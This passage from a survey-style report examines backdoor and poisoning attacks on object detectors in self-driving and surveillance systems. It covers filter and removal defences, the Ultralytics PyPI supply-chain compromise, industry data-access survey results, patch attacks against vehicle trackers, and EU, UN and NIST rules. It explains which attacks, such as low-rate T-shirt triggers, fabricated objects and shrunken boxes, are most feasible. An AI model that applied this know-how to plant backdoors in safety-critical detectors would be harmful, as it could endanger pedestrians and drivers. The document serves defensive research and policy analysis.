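Zhang reports a 90% improvement in backdoor removal over fine-tuning. This appears to be the relative increase in average precision on triggered images, for example from 14.9 to 28.5. Zhang does not report an attack success rate. The stated accuracy loss of less than 4% fits only a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, since clean accuracy fell by five to eight points compared with the original detectors.

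The last column is also hard to believe. The scores on clean and triggered images are identical to three decimal places for all four detectors, and so are the separate scores for small, medium and large objects. The trigger was a white patch on every object, which should lower even a clean detector's accuracy. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, a Faster R-CNN without a backdoor lost about two points. The table may therefore contain an error, and another team would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the results.

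Even if the results hold, the method does not work on one-stage detectors such as YOLO and FCOS, which have no region proposer.

### Filtering images before training

A user who trains the detector can try to remove poisoned data before training. Abbasi and colleagues consider filters effective against many datasets poisoned with patch triggers and false labels. Such filters often compare the internal features of all training images in a class to find a group that differs from the rest. This is harder for object detectors because one image can contain many objects, and a person whose bounding box the attacker has deleted no longer belongs to any class.

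*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), written with military detectors in mind, avoids the problem by using only the pixels of an image. Its filter uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained on ordinary photographs, so it should reconstruct an artificial patch poorly. The filter measures the reconstruction error in every 25-pixel-wide square of the image and flags the image if the largest error is unusually high compared with the errors in squares from clean images.

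The test set contained every image twice, once clean and once with a colourful patch at a random position. The filter's AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.97 on both COCO and VOC and 0.94 on a small set of military and civilian vehicles. PAD, an existing patch detector, scored 0.63, 0.73 and 0.90 respectively. The patch in this comparison was 25 pixels wide, the same as the squares. A defender couldn't normally arrange this match.

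Liezenga and colleagues recommend flagging an image if the error of its worst square exceeds a threshold set at the 95th percentile of clean squares or higher. A 320 by 320 pixel image holds 144 non-overlapping squares. If their errors were independent, fewer than one clean image in a thousand would have every square below the 95th percentile. Neighbouring squares resemble each other, so more clean images would pass in practice, but a usable threshold probably has to be much closer to the 100th percentile.

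Even a good filter may leave enough poisoned images for an attack to work. If the filter's scores for clean and poisoned images follow bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUROC of 0.965 catches about 82% of poisoned images while discarding 5% of clean ones. In a dataset of 10,000 images with 500 poisoned, about 90 poisoned images would remain, or 1% of what is left. The T-shirt attack in *TransCAB* needed only 20 poisoned images. For classifiers, *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) also found that none of the filters it tested caught enough poisoned images to produce a clean model.

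Crude poisoning may be noticeable without a filter because it can also worsen detection on clean images. When Liezenga and colleagues tried global misclassification on their vehicle images, the ASR never exceeded 40% with 30% of the images poisoned. With 40% poisoned, it reached 52%, but the F1 score on clean images, which combines precision and recall, fell from 94 to 72. The detectors often mislabelled vehicles as frequently in clean images as in images with a patch, so they had partly learned the wrong labels in general instead of associating them with the trigger.

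A pixel filter cannot find poison that exists only in the annotations, such as the relabelled people under umbrellas in the attack by Zhao and colleagues. It may also miss a T-shirt used as a trigger, because T-shirts are normal in photographs. The filter would have to examine images like those in *TransCAB* after the training software has shrunk them.

There seems to be little published work on checking annotations for backdoors, or on training detectors in a way that resists poisoned data. A simple check for deleted boxes would be to run a trusted detector over the training images and list every confident detection without a matching annotation. Someone would have to review the list, since honest annotators miss objects too. One warning sign would be many missing boxes around people who wear the same shirt or stand beside the same object.

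## Evidence from deployed systems and supply chains

In the studies discussed so far, researchers planted all the backdoors themselves, in models they controlled. None of these studies documents a trigger backdoor that an outsider planted in a deployed driving or surveillance detector. Poisoning of other AI systems, however, seems to happen outside the laboratory. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) mentions cases from an earlier industry survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022).

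The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. A backdoored detector works normally until the trigger appears, and the attacker may need to use the trigger only once. If a surveillance system misses an intruder, no alarm goes off, and the operators may have no reason to review the recording. A car crash would prompt an investigation, but the failure could look like an ordinary mistake because detectors without backdoors miss people too. To tell the difference, investigators would have to suspect that a particular object was the trigger and show it to the detector again.

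A scan could find a backdoor before it does harm, but existing scanners are research software, and few operators are likely to have run one. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers averaged about 50 on a scale from 1 to 100 and varied too widely for the researchers to use.

Missing reports are somewhat better evidence against backdoors with common triggers such as umbrellas, which passers-by would set off by accident.

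### Malicious code in a YOLO package

One documented attack reached software that many developers use to build detectors. In December 2024, someone released tampered versions of Ultralytics, a package for training and running YOLO models, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of Python software. Schneier, in *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*, dates the first tampered version to 4 December and gives the package almost 60 million downloads. That figure covers all versions, so it does not show how many people installed a tampered one.

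According to OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, the code added in the attack downloaded and ran a cryptocurrency miner when a user loaded a YOLO model. The attack did not involve a trigger. The added code was missing from the project's public source code, so a developer who read the source before installing the package would not have found it.

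According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker first tampered with a cache that the project used to build its releases, so the project's own publishing system sent out malicious versions. The attacker later released more of them with an old access token that nobody had revoked. Investigators could distinguish the two methods because the publishing system leaves a signed record of each release, and the later versions had none. PyPI removed four versions in total.

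In the Ultralytics case, attackers ran code on developers' computers to mine cryptocurrency. If such a computer trains detectors, an attacker with the same access could change the loss function, as BadDet+ and the SPONGE and BLINDING attacks require. Nobody is known to have used this kind of access for a backdoor.

A backdoor would also be harder to find than the miner, because mining takes a lot of computing power and investigators could read the code that started it. PyPI advises projects not to accept binary files from contributors, because people can't easily review them. But a detector's weights are binary files, and a project that distributes detectors needs them.

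Some file formats for weights on model-sharing sites allow code to run when a user opens the file, and a security program can scan for that code. The scan will not find a trigger backdoor, which consists only of numbers that look like any other weights. A checksum or digital signature can confirm that nobody altered the file after its publisher released it, but it cannot detect a backdoor that the publisher planted.

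### Where companies get their data and models

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, to compare the access attackers have in research papers with what they would have in practice. About 72% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said anyone could. Only 4.7% reported outside access to both the training data and the data their model receives in use, and a backdoor attack requires both. For cameras, the 6.6% may be the better guide, since anyone can carry a trigger past a camera and an attacker would then need access only to the training data.

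Training data that is closed to outsiders may still come from public sources. Among the participants who kept their training data closed, 47% used no public data, but at least 42% used some, and 10% got more than three quarters of their data from public sources. The table compares the share of data from public sources with the share that attackers altered in 32 research papers on backdoors.

| Share of training data | Papers in which the attacker altered this share | Practitioners who got this share from public sources |
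|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 20 | under 10.7% (estimate) |
| Over 30% | 0 | under 30.3% (estimate) |

An attacker would normally control only a small part of the public data, so the poisoning rates of 10% to 30% in the main experiments by Chan and colleagues would be hard to reach. The T-shirt attack in *TransCAB* needed 20 images out of about 14,000, which is much closer to what an outsider might manage.

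Pretrained models seem to be an easier way to plant a backdoor. About 48% of participants fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24% said they used none. The generation attack by Chan and colleagues remained almost as effective after such fine-tuning. Even more participants (89%) used open-source code, so an attack like the one on Ultralytics could affect most of them.

The survey is less informative about outsourced annotation. It distinguished access within a company, including its clients, from access by third parties or the general public, and a hired annotation firm does not clearly fit either group. Such a firm could carry out Zhao and colleagues' umbrella attack, which changes only the annotations.

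The survey by Grosse and colleagues covered AI in general, so its results are only a rough guide to companies that train detectors. Only about 25 participants worked for car makers or their suppliers. More than half of all participants used data with at most 1,000 values per example, whereas a colour image of 320 by 320 pixels has about 307,000. Grosse and colleagues add that attackers may have routes that practitioners don't know about.

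### When a missed sign becomes a missed stop

Most evidence on whole vehicles comes from studies of adversarial patches, which fool a normally trained detector. These studies are only indirect evidence about backdoors, but they show how the rest of a car responds when its detector fails.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed full-size stop signs with patches from earlier studies. They filmed the signs from the driver's side of the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found them in each of nine distance ranges. They then fed detections at those rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from the Baidu Apollo driving system, and standard speed and steering control.

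The car never ran a stop sign in ten trials at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, although the best patch had a 71% success rate against its detector. The tracker had always registered the sign before the car reached its braking distance. At 30 mph the braking distance is about 15 metres, and YOLOv3 still detected a patched sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

The 71% figure overstates the patch's effect. It is the average miss rate over nine distance ranges, and by the same measure the detector, YOLOv2, missed a clean sign 66% of the time. It could not detect even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about attacks that work well at the distances where a car has to brake. When the researchers redesigned the patches using realistic sign sizes and the car's braking behaviour, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70%.

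A backdoor would have to meet the same requirement, which is difficult with a small trigger. The detector may find the sign from a distance at which the trigger is still too small to work, and the tracker may then keep the sign in memory.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put patches on stop signs and 25 mph signs and drove four production car models from leading US brands past them. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 52% in the papers that introduced the attacks. However, one attack worked every time against a particular function.

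The researchers did not have access to the cars' detectors, so they had to design the patches on other models and hope they would also work on the cars. A backdoor attack would not have this problem, because the weakness is already in the car's own detector.

The second explanation applies to backdoors too. Once these cars detected a sign, they remembered its type and position until they had passed it, however long that took. Ordinary trackers typically forget an object within three seconds. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a false sign needs only one success. If an attack has an independent chance *p* of working at each of *n* moments, the chances of success are

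$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^n,\qquad P_{\text{false sign}}=1-(1-p)^n$$

If a system remembers every sign it detects and has ten independent chances to detect one, an attack that works 80% of the time hides a real sign in only 11% of cases, because it must succeed all ten times. An attack that works 20% of the time creates a false sign in 89% of cases, because it needs to succeed only once. Real errors are not independent, but the researchers' calculations show the same asymmetry. When they accounted for the system's memory, the reported success rates of several attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less.

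Generation attacks may therefore be the bigger danger for traffic signs, especially since they are the easiest backdoors to plant in most experiments. This argument does not apply to pedestrians, because a car can't assume that a person will stay in one place.

### False objects and wrong positions

In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), simulated cars share what their sensors detect and an attacker falsifies the shared data. The resulting errors resemble those of backdoors that invent or move objects, although this attack is not a backdoor either. The victim car braked for no reason on 9 of 12 roads, losing on average 52% of its speed within a second. In another test, the attack shifted a stopped vehicle out of the victim's lane. The victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs, and in the worst one it was still travelling at 22 km/h about 60 centimetres, or 0.1 seconds, from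 impact. With so few runs, the true rate of late braking could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

A tracker offers little protection if the detector finds an object but draws its box in the wrong place or at the wrong size. *ShrinkBox* (2025) describes a backdoor that shrinks boxes to disrupt collision avoidance. Suppose a car estimates distance from box height, and a vehicle 1.5 metres tall appears 50 pixels high at 30 metres. If the backdoor shrinks the box to 40 pixels, the car estimates the distance as 37.5 metres and may brake too late, even though it detected the vehicle in every frame.

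*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) tested a backdoor on a pre-release version of a commercial self-driving vehicle in a closed area. The vehicle hit cardboard boxes in eight of ten trials with a visual trigger and stopped every time without one. The backdoor was in an embodied agent, an AI system that controls a machine, and not in an object detector. The test shows that a backdoor can keep a real vehicle from stopping, but it does not show how often a backdoored detector would cause a crash.

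A second camera would be a poor safeguard if both cameras used the same backdoored detector and could see the trigger. A separately trained detector would be a better check. A map of stop signs could help when the detector misses a sign, but not when it misses a pedestrian. Researchers could measure the value of such safeguards with the procedure from *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a study of adversarial patches on simulated pedestrians. The study first records the detector's output, then tests whether the car stops.

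There is less evidence on whole surveillance systems. Le Roux and colleagues followed attacks through a complete face recognition system, but that system identifies people at close range. The filmed T-shirt trials measured only the detector's output.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which mentions poisoning by name, requires "high-risk" AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pretrained components. This covers poisoned photographs as well as backdoored models that developers download and fine-tune. The article does not prescribe a particular test, such as a scan for triggers.

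As of December 2026, this requirement does not yet apply. A July 2026 amendment, available on EUR-Lex, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under Annex I. The rules will cover older systems only if their design changes significantly after these dates, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

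Many person detectors may fall outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page excludes cameras that only detect the presence of people from the biometrics category, and gives thermal cameras that find trespassers on railway tracks as an example. But the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page counts camera systems as high-risk if they directly protect the perimeter of critical infrastructure. The same intruder detector could therefore fall under Article 15 at a power station but not at a warehouse. The boundary may be hard to draw even at a power station, because the same page excludes patrol robots in heating plants on the grounds that they can only detect problems and not act on them.

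Developers also have little official guidance on which measures are "appropriate". Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply if it follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards has appeared, on quality management. The amendment, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds another way to comply. A system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on digital products, will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

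### Rules for vehicles and guidance in the United States

Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to the detector in a self-driving car. Vehicles belong to a group of products with their own safety laws, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to that group. According to the European Commission's *Article 109* page, the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain new technical rules for vehicles. Under the July amendment, the laws for such products are expected to include matching requirements "in due course", but the amendment sets no date.

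UN Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity, which the EU has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024, requires car makers to run a cybersecurity management system, manage risks from suppliers and monitor their vehicles for attacks. A backdoored detector from a supplier would presumably count as a supplier risk, but the regulation mainly covers manufacturers' processes and does not include a test for backdoors.

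NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is voluntary guidance that gives companies and regulators common terms. Its definition of backdoor poisoning covers only misclassification, so a company that designed its tests around that definition might check whether a sticker makes a detector label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but not whether a T-shirt makes it fail to detect a person.
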